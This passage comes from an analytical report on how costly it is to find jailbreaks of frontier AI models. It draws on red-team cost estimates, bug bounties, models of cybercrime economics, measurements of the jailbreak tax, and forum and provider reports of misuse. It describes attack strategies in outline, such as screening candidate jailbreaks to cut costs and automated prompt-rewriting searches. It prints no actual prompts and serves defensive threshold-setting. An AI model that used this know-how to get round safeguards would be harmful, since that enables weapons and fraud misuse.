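The price per attempt depends on the length of the text and the developer's rates. The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests. In the main estimate, the attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and drops those that succeed on fewer than four. Each remaining candidate gets 103 attempts in total, which is enough, by a standard statistical calculation, to distinguish an 85 per cent success rate from a 75 per cent one. The number of candidates tried depends on how common universal jailbreaks are in the pool.

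The correction for near-duplicates raises the estimate when the successful jailbreaks share most of their techniques, because ten variations on one idea amount to one weakness rather than ten. The correction is partly a matter of judgement. A near-duplicate is as useful as any other jailbreak to an attacker drawing at random from FAR.AI's own pool, but the correction matters for attackers with different pools, who may never think of that one idea.

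Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt costs 2 cents, one candidate in 50 is universal, a tenth of all candidates pass screening, and the correction doubles the cost. The attacker makes 8 attempts on every candidate and another 95 on a tenth of them, an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate. The expected cost is then 0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $35. An attacker who gave every candidate the full 103 attempts would pay $206.

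The next table shows the estimates for the two weaker models, with and without screening. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, every entry is "over $14,200".

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
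| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

These estimates are higher than the headline averages, even though they are for a single jailbreak. If candidates succeed independently and the testing method stays the same, the average cost per jailbreak equals the expected cost of the first. The estimates are higher here because the sequential attacker's figure includes a more demanding final check, gives less credit to borderline candidates and corrects for near-duplicates. The headline averages also count a success in any of the five domains, whereas each entry in the table covers one domain. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives an average of $24, compared with $206 for a sequential attacker. A threshold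 stated in dollars is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how the cost is calculated.

#### How the attacker's method changes the price

Screening alone cuts the median cost across the five domains from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5, and from $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost falls even though the safeguards are the same, because the attacker stops wasting attempts on candidates that fail early. With three screening attempts per candidate instead of eight, the medians fall further, to $122 and $285. With 30, they rise to $323 and $979, because screening becomes the main expense.

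How certain an attacker needs to be that a jailbreak works matters about as much. Timm and colleagues varied the number of attempts in the final check from 21 to 441, and the cost rose roughly in proportion. A criminal who is content with a jailbreak that seems to work most of the time might need only 21. None of these changes altered the ranking of the models, so the test is better for comparing safeguards than for estimating a particular attacker's cost.

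The cost of finding a jailbreak also depends on luck, which an average doesn't show. In a random search where every candidate has the same chance of success, nearly one attacker in ten succeeds before spending a tenth of the average cost. If the average is $5,000, ten independent attackers with $500 each have about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, the same chance as one attacker with $5,000. For single-event harms, the number of attackers therefore matters as well as what each can afford.

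#### What "over $14,200" means

When no candidate succeeds, the formula divides by zero. Timm and colleagues avoid this by using the largest expected number of successes that is still plausible after finding none. That number is about three at 95 per cent confidence, however many candidates the testers tried. If a pool this size contained three universal jailbreaks on average, a test would find none only 5 per cent of the time. The $14,200 is roughly what the search would cost on average if universal jailbreaks were that common. They may be much rarer or not exist at all, so the true average cost could be far higher. An individual attacker could get lucky and pay less.

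The $14,200 figure reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any model. It is the same for four models with different safeguards, and Timm and colleagues give the same bound with and without screening. Their formula implies that screening should lower it considerably, since an attacker who drops a candidate after eight attempts doesn't pay for the other 95. A cautious reader would apply the figure only to an attacker who tests every candidate in full.

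It also covers only static attacks, because Timm and colleagues left out adaptive ones, which cost more to run but can be particularly effective against the strongest models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood every candidate in FAR.AI's test.

Other omissions make the figures too low. The estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, including its collection of techniques, the software for combining them and the judge. They exclude wages and the cost of accounts that the developer bans during the search. According to the announcement, the figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and are not market prices. The testers also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so an attacker might pay for a jailbreak and get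 incorrect instructions.

FAR.AI has also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which does not depend on price. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably obtains usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails is open to attacks other developers already block, but passing doesn't show that a model is secure. In their cost tables, Timm and colleagues label safeguards weak below $500 and strong above $5,000. They don't derive these limits from what any attacker could afford, so a developer should work that out before adopting them as a threshold.

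The published results are for models as they stood in June and July 2026, and FAR.AI plans to add each major release. A new version isn't necessarily better protected in every domain. The red-teamer's list yielded ten biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains it yielded about as many or more against the newer model.

### Expert hours

Usage fees are often a small part of the cost of a search. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, five hours of an expert's time costs $500, more than twice the highest finite estimate for Grok 4.5 with screening. Skilled labour may be the main expense for models that withstand cheap automated attacks, so some testers report the time spent.

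The AI Security Institute (AISI) times its own red-teamers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a 40-fold rise in expert effort between two tests of biological misuse safeguards. For the earlier model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one.

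The hours exclude the time someone else had already spent discovering the public attack and the years of practice the red-teamers brought to the new one. Each figure also comes from a single search. If an expert's chance of success were the same in every hour, one seven-hour search would be consistent with a true average anywhere from about two hours to more than 250. The rise in effort is probably real, because the later model needed a new jailbreak and the earlier one did not, but 40 is a very rough estimate of its size.

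The gap between domains can be nearly as large as the gap between models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, a 30-fold difference. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured a fivefold difference in FLOPs. Davies attributes the difference in time to companies' investment in protecting against a narrow set of requests. For other recent models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours depending on the provider. Davies calls time a rough metric and says the team is working on better ones.

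A developer who reports only the five hours could badly mislead readers about how well the model would resist misuse for fraud or hacking. FAR.AI's results follow a similar pattern. Random search found no biology jailbreak for any of the four models, but it easily found several kinds of jailbreak for two of them in every other domain.

#### Three thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

The largest published totals for attackers' effort come from two tests of classifiers, both described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The first was a bug bounty in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of them got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, which was the condition for winning up to $15,000.

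This result applies to a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run to be practical. The requirement was also stricter than FAR.AI's 75 per cent bar, because one unanswered question meant failure.

The second test was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, held over a week in February 2025. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one winner's jailbreak universal and another's borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

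Two features made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-maker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated them once it discovered a weakness.

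#### The rule of three

It is tempting to conclude from the bounty that a universal jailbreak takes more than 3,000 hours to find. The evidence supports a weaker claim. Suppose that success comes at a constant rate of r per hour of work. The chance of no success in T hours is then:

e^(−rT)

If successes occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. After T hours without a success, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the three plausible successes in FAR.AI's bound come from the same reasoning. After 3,000 hours without a success, the upper limit is one success per 1,000 hours.

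At that rate, an attacker who works for 100 hours has nearly a 10 per cent chance of success. If 20 attackers each work for 100 hours, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 per cent. The true rate may be lower, but the bounty result cannot rule out one this high. To bring the limit down to one success per 10,000 hours, testers would need 30,000 hours without a success.

The challenge and bounty results are close when expressed as rates, even though one system was jailbroken and the other was not. One success in 3,700 hours is consistent, at the same level of confidence, with a rate as high as one per 780 hours. The upper limits for the two tests differ by less than a third, but someone judging the safeguards from the headlines would see a pass and a failure. Adding the two tests' hours together would be wrong because they had different questions and rules.

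#### Why 183 people are not one team

The calculation assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a success, no matter who works it or what that person has already tried. This is reasonable for FAR.AI's random search, because the attacker learns nothing from one candidate that helps to choose the next. People learn from their attempts, so their chance of success also depends on how the hours are divided among them.

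The 183 participants in the bounty averaged about 16 hours each. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker needs 40 hours to learn how the classifiers respond and then finds universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 100 hours. If all 183 people stopped after 16 hours, they would never find one, even if Anthropic repeated the bounty many times, but one person who kept going would find one after 140 hours on average. The bounty's total of 3,000 hours would therefore not measure how long a persistent attacker needs.

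All four successes in the challenge came on the last two of its seven days, which suggests that learning mattered. If each participant's chance of passing had been constant and the effort even, the probability of this would have been below 1 per cent. Cash prizes may partly explain the timing, because Anthropic announced them only on the third day and people may have worked harder afterwards.

Separate participants also duplicate each other's work. Many will begin with the same well-known techniques, so the hundredth person's first hour adds little. A team would record what had failed, divide up the remaining ideas and build on partial successes. But a crowd brings more varied ideas, and a small team may spend months on an approach that fails. So 3,000 hours from a crowd may be better evidence about many casual attackers than 3,000 hours from one team, but worse evidence about a single persistent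 attacker.

Developers can use both kinds of tester. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later version of the classifiers, credits red-teamers supported by the bounty company HackerOne, as well as the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI. Total hours would be more informative if testers also published how the hours were distributed among participants. An average of 16 hours could mean that everyone tried for two days, or that a few people worked for hundreds of hours while most gave up after one. In the second case, the test would provide some evidence about persistent attackers. Testers could also record how many questions each participant had answered after 10, 20 and 50 hours. If that number was still rising when people stopped, the absence of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of what another 50 hours would have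 produced.

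## Estimating what a criminal will spend on the search

Whether anyone would put in those extra 50 hours depends on what a working jailbreak is worth to them. For a criminal who wants money, the search is an investment. It pays if the jailbreak will earn more than it cost to find, after allowing for the risk of punishment and for what the criminal could have earned without it. In symbols, a search pays when:

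U × g > S + q × L

U is the number of times the attacker will use the jailbreak before it stops working, and g is the extra profit from each use compared with the best alternative. S is the search cost, q is the probability of getting caught, and L is the loss if that happens.

| Quantity | What it includes | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| U, uses | Every use until the jailbreak stops working | Jailbreak lifetime multiplied by the rate of use in past misuse cases |
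| g, extra profit per use | Profit with the jailbreak minus profit with the best alternative | Criminals' earnings and prices, plus trials that compare the jailbroken model with the alternative |
| S, search cost | Money, computation and labour, including replacement accounts | Red-team hours at a realistic wage, plus the cost of automated searches |
| q, probability of getting caught | Identification that leads to real punishment | Share of test attackers that monitoring identifies, multiplied by the share of such cases that end in arrest |
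| L, loss if caught | Prison, fines, seized earnings, lost business | Sentences and seizures in similar cases |

A "use" can be any unit that earns money, such as one fraud campaign, as long as U and g refer to the same unit. An account ban is counted in S, as the price of a new account, so it should not be counted again in L. For most petty criminals, q is probably so small that the right-hand side is little more than the search cost.

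The hardest quantity to estimate is g. If a freely available model writes scam messages just as well, g is zero, and a criminal has no reason to search even if finding a jailbreak costs nothing. If g is positive, a rational criminal would pay at most U × g − q × L for a search.

The condition covers the decision to start. Once a search is under way, the decision to continue depends only on the next hour, not on the money already spent. Suppose a jailbreak is worth V to the attacker, an hour of searching costs c, and the attacker puts the chance of success in that hour at r. Another hour is worthwhile as long as r × V is more than c. If attackers learned nothing about r from failing, anyone with a reason to start would continue until they succeeded or ran out of money.

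In practice, failure makes people less hopeful. If an attacker initially expects one success per 50 hours, a standard updating rule lowers the estimate to one per 50 + T hours after T failed hours. If the jailbreak is worth $10,000 and an hour costs $50, this attacker gives up after 150 hours. At $20,000, the attacker gives up after 350 hours, so doubling the prize more than doubles the time spent searching. Partial answers, or news that somebody else has succeeded, would also prolong the search.

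### Why most possible attacks never happen

The reasoning comes from research on ordinary cybercrime. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013) tried to explain why most internet users seem to escape harm each year although many neglect basic precautions. If one weak point were enough to bring an attack, nearly everyone would be a victim. They argue that an attacker who targets millions of people has to make money on average across all of them, including those where the attack fails. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million people's dogs' names would cost far more than those accounts would yield.

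Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition for a profitable attack as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain and C is the cost. The average covers failed attacks as well as successful ones, and the cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. The break-even condition for jailbreaks is a version of this that subtracts the best alternative from the gain and shows the cost of getting caught separately.

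Turning access into money is often the difficult part. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on in an irreversible form. A thief can use each mule for only one or two transfers. According to Herley, the shortage of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. He also cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

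These examples are too old to supply a current value for g, but they show that g is easy to overestimate. A jailbroken model that writes perfect scam messages adds little to the profits of a gang that is short of money mules. Someone estimating g should therefore work out what limits the criminal's income now and whether the model would remove that limit.

Herley also separates attacks by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, such as spam, reaching twice as many people costs only slightly more. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reports that he told a workshop that rewards then grow faster than costs, so attacking everyone as often as possible is profitable. A targeted attack takes separate effort for each victim. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that such an attacker can make up for reaching fewer people only by choosing victims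 of well above average value, which means being able to identify them from outside.

Profitable victims are difficult to pick out when they are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then find some visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else.

A universal jailbreak has the costs of a scalable attack, because a criminal searches for it once and can then reuse it cheaply. It may be worth most in crimes that used to be targeted. Herley counts a scam email based on research into its recipient as a targeted attack, because somebody has to do the research. A model that does it for pennies removes much of the cost per victim. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) found that criminals were already using AI on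 a large scale to deceive people, while most AI-driven attacks on software were still confined to research. Estimates of g based on what targeted fraud earned before such models existed may therefore be too low.

### The work-averse attacker

Criminals who break into computers also avoid unnecessary work. They use exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in software. By one count, attackers were using only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this by the costs: a new exploit takes a large initial effort, while keeping an old one going takes very little. The old exploit earns less over time as people update their software. The attacker therefore waits until its income has fallen far enough to justify developing another. In their model, the best time to switch is:

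T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ)]

C is the cost of developing the new exploit, r is the revenue per compromised machine, and M is the number of additional machines it would reach. λ is the rate at which people fix the old flaw, and δ is how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer if development costs more, and less if each machine brings in more revenue or the exploit would reach more additional machines.

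Allodi, Massacci and Williams could not observe attackers' decisions, so they used data from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. They assembled about 2.3 million records, each linking two successive attacks on similar machines. If attackers are work-averse, the second attack should usually exploit the same flaw as the first, and it did in all four categories of software. A new flaw became the more likely target only when the attacks were around 800 days apart. At 1,000 days, about 20 per cent of the attacks still used the old one. In an earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), Allodi and Massacci put the life of an exploit at two years.

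In the main exception, attackers exploited two separate flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which the model predicts should almost never happen. Allodi and colleagues compared the two exploits and found that the second was largely a rearranged copy of the first and had taken almost no effort to make. Someone who has found one jailbreak may also be able to make another with little effort if the developer's fix blocks only that exact version.

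The evidence for work aversion is only suggestive. The factors in the model explain only about 10 per cent of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce the same pattern, though they think the number of competing sellers makes this less likely.

### What exploits cost on an underground market

For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) observed exploit prices directly by joining a Russian criminal forum, identified only by the pseudonym RuMarket. Building a profile credible enough to gain admission took about six months. The data run from July 2010 to April 2017 and cover 89 exploits for 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software, sold in 38 packages. Allodi left out sellers whom the forum had banned or reported for cheating. The data also exclude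 exploits for flaws that are not yet public, which can be far more valuable.

Exploits cost between $150 and $8,000. Packages sold outright averaged just under $3,000. Exploit kits, which customers rent along with the servers to run them, averaged about $700 per rental and became cheaper over the period. When a package contained several exploits, Allodi divided its price equally among them, so the prices of individual exploits are estimates.

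These sums give a rough idea of what criminals will spend on a reusable tool. Where FAR.AI's search succeeded, its estimates for finding a jailbreak with screening ran from $102 to $581, near the bottom of the RuMarket range. Its lower bound for the models that withstood the test, $14,200, is above the top of that range. The comparison is loose, because a buyer on RuMarket gets a finished product while someone searching for a jailbreak may find nothing. Still, it suggests that the cost of finding a jailbreak in the weaker models would not deter an ordinary customer of such a market.

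The median gap between new exploits for the same company's software was about six months, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than a year. But the time sellers took to offer an exploit after a flaw was published shrank by roughly 30 per cent a year.

Allodi then checked which exploits criminals had used in mass attacks. Symantec had recorded mass attacks using 66 of the 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year. Among exploits of similar severity that attracted similar discussion, those in packages priced twice as high had about half the odds of mass use. The odds were about twice as high when the seller's advertisement had twice as many replies.

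If price itself causes the difference, raising the cost of an attack reduces its use gradually, with no single price at which everyone stops. That would help against harms that grow with the number of attacks. But only 12 exploits in the sample went unused, which is very few for estimating the effects of three factors at once. Buyers of expensive exploits may also have saved them for selected victims, in attacks too small to appear in Symantec's records of mass exploitation.

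### Which lessons apply to jailbreaks

Attackers who have a working jailbreak will probably keep using it before they look for another, and most will try cheap methods before expensive ones. The pace of the exploit market is a poor guide to how often they will need a new one, because it depends on how slowly people update their software. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which a patch could take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of vulnerable machines, so attackers can keep using an old exploit long after a fix exists. A jailbreak, by contrast, works against one provider, which can block it for every customer in a single update.

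Central patching lowers U, which makes each search less attractive. But attackers who stay in business have to search more often, because they can't keep using an old discovery for two years. A developer should therefore not use the six-month gap on RuMarket to forecast how often new jailbreaks will appear. How long a jailbreak lasts depends on how quickly the provider notices it and how well the fix covers its variants.

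The provider can also see the jailbreak in use, because every jailbroken request passes through its systems, whereas an exploit runs on victims' computers. Heavy use earns more but makes discovery more likely, so U and q rise together, and a careful criminal may use a good jailbreak sparingly. Multiplying a jailbreak's expected lifetime under light use by the income from heavy use would overstate its value.

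### How much a jailbreak damages the answers

The profit from each use depends on the quality of the answers, and some jailbreaks make the model worse at its task. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a definition:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Because it is hard to check whether instructions for a bomb are correct, "The Jailbreak Tax" made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. It measured accuracy only on questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals do not affect the figure.

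The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 per cent, and it had no clear relation to how often a jailbreak got past the refusals. It was among the highest for PAIR, in which a second model revises the prompt. Among Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the tax was no lower for the larger ones. A developer reading these results in 2025 could reasonably have hoped that many successful jailbreaks would be of little use to criminals.

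There is now less reason to hope that jailbreaks will make models much less capable. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of harmless biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from professional red-teamers or Anthropic's bug bounty. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7 per cent. One reason for the difference is that weaker models often failed to understand requests that a jailbreak had disguised.

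The two papers did not test the same attacks. The largest losses in the earlier paper came from attacks in which another model rewrites the question, and Zhu and colleagues tested none of these. The decline within their own results is more convincing because they tried the same jailbreaks on weak and strong models. However, all of those models come from one company, and the researchers had to assume that losses on harmless questions match losses on harmful ones.

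The average tax is low, but most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past current safeguards, so the tax on those that do matters more. An automated attack got past them most reliably, evading Anthropic's classifiers on 92 to 100 per cent of 25 harmful requests, depending on the model. It reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning by 2 per cent. Another jailbreak evaded the classifiers 52 to 92 per cent of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

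The tax remains for harder work. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8 per cent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40 per cent. Criminals who jailbreak a model to run an attack from start to finish may therefore still lose much of its performance.

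Even a small tax can matter if the attacker has a good alternative. Suppose a use of the model is worth $100 without any loss of quality, and the best alternative is worth $80. A 10 per cent tax cuts the extra profit from using the model from $20 to $10. If the alternative is worth only $10, the same tax cuts the extra profit from $90 to $80. This assumes that profit falls in proportion to accuracy. It could fall by less, because a scam message can contain mistakes and still work, or by more, because one wrong step can ruin a chemical synthesis.

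Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning scored higher when jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, on all five sets of questions. An attacker whose only alternative is a model like Sonnet 4.5 would therefore still gain from the jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the jailbreak tax unless they have measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. When setting a threshold, it is sensible to start by assuming the tax is zero.

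### Where profit stops being a guide

The break-even condition limits what an attacker will spend only if the gain is finite and the search costs something. Herley makes this point about his own version of the condition, and he restricts his argument to attackers who want money.

Attackers seeking mass harm earn nothing from success, so what they spend on the search is limited by their budget. If successes come at a constant rate, an attacker who spends B on a search that costs S on average succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−B/S). The novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has less than $30,000. Spending the full $30,000 on a search with an average cost of $14,200 would give about an 88 per cent chance of success. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the average search cost would have to be about $3 million. A real attacker would need to keep some money for materials and equipment,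 and might see a better use for the rest. Even so, a threshold based on criminals' profits would be far too low for this case.

States don't need a profit either. They pay their hackers a salary whether or not a search succeeds, and the hackers seldom face prosecution, although discovery could ruin an operation. Allodi and colleagues leave such groups out of their model because the groups choose a few valuable targets and have the resources to prepare an attack for each one. Whether the search is worthwhile for a state depends on what the same team could achieve in that time by another method. A state with skilled hackers may gain little from a jailbroken model on tasks they already do well, but much more on tasks where it lacks people.

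Other attackers want admiration. Allodi and colleagues allow revenue in their model to include praise on hacker forums, but nobody has a good way to convert praise into dollars. The behavior of forum members after a failed attempt is better evidence of their persistence than any assumed dollar value.

Automation weakens the argument because software that runs the search unattended removes most of the labour cost. In the work-averse model, as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero, the attacker no longer saves anything by waiting and becomes the "all-powerful" attacker of traditional security theory, who may exploit any flaw at any time. Guo and colleagues expect advanced AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly for economic reasons.

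Costs will not fall to zero. Herley points out that if attacks were free, criminals would attack every target continuously, and they do not. An automated search still needs computing power, paid access to the target model and a supply of accounts to replace those that the developer bans. The developer influences the cost of access and accounts through its prices, its identity checks and the speed of its bans. A threshold stated in expert hours needs revising as automated searches improve, because a program that costs a few dollars to run may become able to do seven hours of a specialist's work overnight.

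## What cybercrime forums show about attackers' persistence

The break-even condition gives the point at which a rational criminal should stop searching. Researchers have to observe real criminals to find out where they stop, and the largest open record of their behaviour comes from forums where they trade tools, advice and complaints. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses these forums to study how cybercriminals have taken up AI.

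### How the researchers chose what to read

The posts come from CrimeBB, a collection the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has copied from open and dark-web forums. It holds more than 100 million posts from over 15 years, on subjects ranging from account theft and romance scams to cheating in video games. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words related to AI and found 808,526 threads. They kept the 97,895 that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

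Two researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics that a statistical model had identified. The other 2,603 were threads that a small language model had labelled as about coding or hacking with AI. One of the researchers also went through more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours on the forums themselves. The team later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 from the longer period.

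This design is better suited to studying how criminals write code with AI than how long they search for jailbreaks. The language model selected four-fifths of the threads in the main sample and 548 of the 575 in the later one, and its instructions did not mention jailbreaks. About one in five of the threads it chose had nothing to do with AI-assisted coding. Hughes and colleagues warn that its selection would have been misleading without the random samples. They did not count complaints about failed searches or measure how long anyone kept trying, so their findings on jailbreaks are a summary of what members wrote.

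### From early success to frustration

Forum members had some early success in jailbreaking the main chatbots. Sellers also advertised "Dark AI" products, chatbots supposedly built for crime, but most of the discussion was speculation and requests for free access. Many reviewers found the products of little use. In 2024, people who said they had developed one of the best-known products admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone with a well-known jailbreak could do as well or better.

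After late 2024, many forum members complained that jailbreaks were increasingly hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some turned to open-weight models that they could run offline, where old jailbreaks keep working because the developer can't patch the models. These models were slower, gave worse answers and needed substantial computing power. In the first half of 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, and the methods had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that the developers' countermeasures were fairly successful. However, one member claimed that spring to have a method that worked on most prompts.

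If a jailbreak lasts only about a week, that limits how much the search for it can be worth. Many of the small AI schemes on the forums, such as selling machine-written e-books, bring in only a few hundred dollars a week. If a scheme earns $300 a week and its jailbreak lasts one week, the search is worth at most $300, even if all the income depends on the jailbreak. FAR.AI's estimates of the search cost for its two weaker models, with screening, ran from $102 to $581, so some of those searches would pay and others would not. Most of the schemes don't need a jailbreak, so the real value is even lower.

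The one-week figure probably applies to jailbreaks that people shared. Developers can read the forums too, and a jailbreak with hundreds of users leaves more traces in their logs than one with a single user. A jailbreak that someone keeps secret and uses sparingly may work for much longer.

### Why weak safeguards may still hinder crime at scale

Hughes and colleagues argue that safeguards matter even when they are fairly easy to bypass. Many of the schemes on these forums earn very little per victim or per web page, so they are profitable only at large scale, which requires automation. An automated scheme that depends on a jailbreak stops when the jailbreak stops working, and its owner earns nothing more from it until they find another.

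If each jailbreak lasts seven days and takes three days to replace (invented figures), the scheme is idle 30 per cent of the time. If jailbreaks last only three days, it is idle half the time. A business with thin margins may not survive that, even if its owner always finds a new jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues compare this disruption with "whack-a-mole" action against cybercrime services, which never eliminates them but makes taking part more costly.

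In 2023, one seller of fake nude images of real women charged $1 for a picture and $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues infer that safeguards had created a skill barrier, since buyers were paying for something they could not easily make themselves. They contrast this with early 2026, when the image generator in Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, let untrained users produce such pictures at scale. They suggest tracking prices to measure how well safeguards work. But at $1 a picture, the barrier stopped almost nobody who was willing to pay.

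Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards of this kind "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers", and that specialists with enough time and skill will still get around them. Their argument therefore applies to volume harms, where interruptions reduce the total damage. Someone planning a single attack may need a jailbreak for only a few days, and loses little if it stops working afterwards.

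### Other explanations for the frustration

Low demand could produce much the same pattern as strong safeguards. Forum members used AI mainly for get-rich-quick schemes, petty fraud and passive income, and much of that work, such as filling websites with text, needs no jailbreak. Those who used it to write code mostly wanted help with ordinary programming, and they had ready-made scripts for the criminal parts. Hughes and colleagues found that technical skill matters little to these businesses. The g in the break-even condition was therefore small, so many members would have given up quickly even against weak safeguards.

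If people give up because of safeguards, they should continue to do so as long as the safeguards stay equally strong. If they give up because demand is low, persistence will grow as models become more useful to criminals. The Grok episode comes closest to separating these explanations, because people already wanted abusive images before Grok made them easier to produce. It supports the first explanation for image abuse, but there is no similar comparison for hacking or fraud.

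Successful attackers may also keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that forum members gain status and customers by showing off methods that work, so real success should have produced guides and tools for sale. They did see plenty of such discussion about spam websites and social media bots, where AI was proving useful. Their argument is reasonable for coding techniques, which lose little value when others learn them, but weaker for jailbreaks, because publishing one helps the developer block it.

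A decline in discussion can also mean success. In the data from Hughes and colleagues, threads about writing web articles automatically peaked early and then declined, and the researchers suggest that members stopped discussing the methods because the methods had begun to work. The same could be true of some jailbreaks. The complaints are more informative than silence, but they come from people whose searches had failed or whose jailbreaks had stopped working.

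The study also covers only forums that anyone can join, which leaves out invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations and states. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes one such group, which a study of open forums would have missed. The company banned ChatGPT accounts used to develop malware, and linked them to Russian-speaking criminals because the users had posted evidence of their work in the criminals' own Telegram channel.

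Finally, forum posts are a poor record of what people do. A member who complains that nothing works may keep searching for weeks, and one who boasts about a jailbreak may never use it to commit a crime.

### What AI companies see on their own systems

Companies that run models can see requests directly, and some of the users they describe are far more persistent than the typical forum member. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including Russian espionage, data theft for ransom and weapons development.

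A French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media outlets and think tanks in Europe for a month, using Claude only through access keys stolen from other customers. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Usage fees would not have limited this person's search for a jailbreak, because someone else was paying them. A group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles, although safeguards blocked many of its requests. When a test launch apparently failed, the group came back within hours to find out why. The operator of a service for virologists regained access within days of a ban.

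The clearest example of a large search comes from an AI laboratory that wanted to copy Claude's hidden reasoning to train its own model. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the laboratory used the ones that succeeded in a larger campaign. It tried eight times as many candidates as FAR.AI did in its test, where all 1,500 failed. Those failures could not rule out a success rate of one in 500, at which 12,000 attempts would produce about 24 successes. The laboratory's search shows how far an organisation with money and staff may go, but it is not evidence of how well Claude's weapons safeguards work, because the laboratory wanted training data and not help with a weapon.

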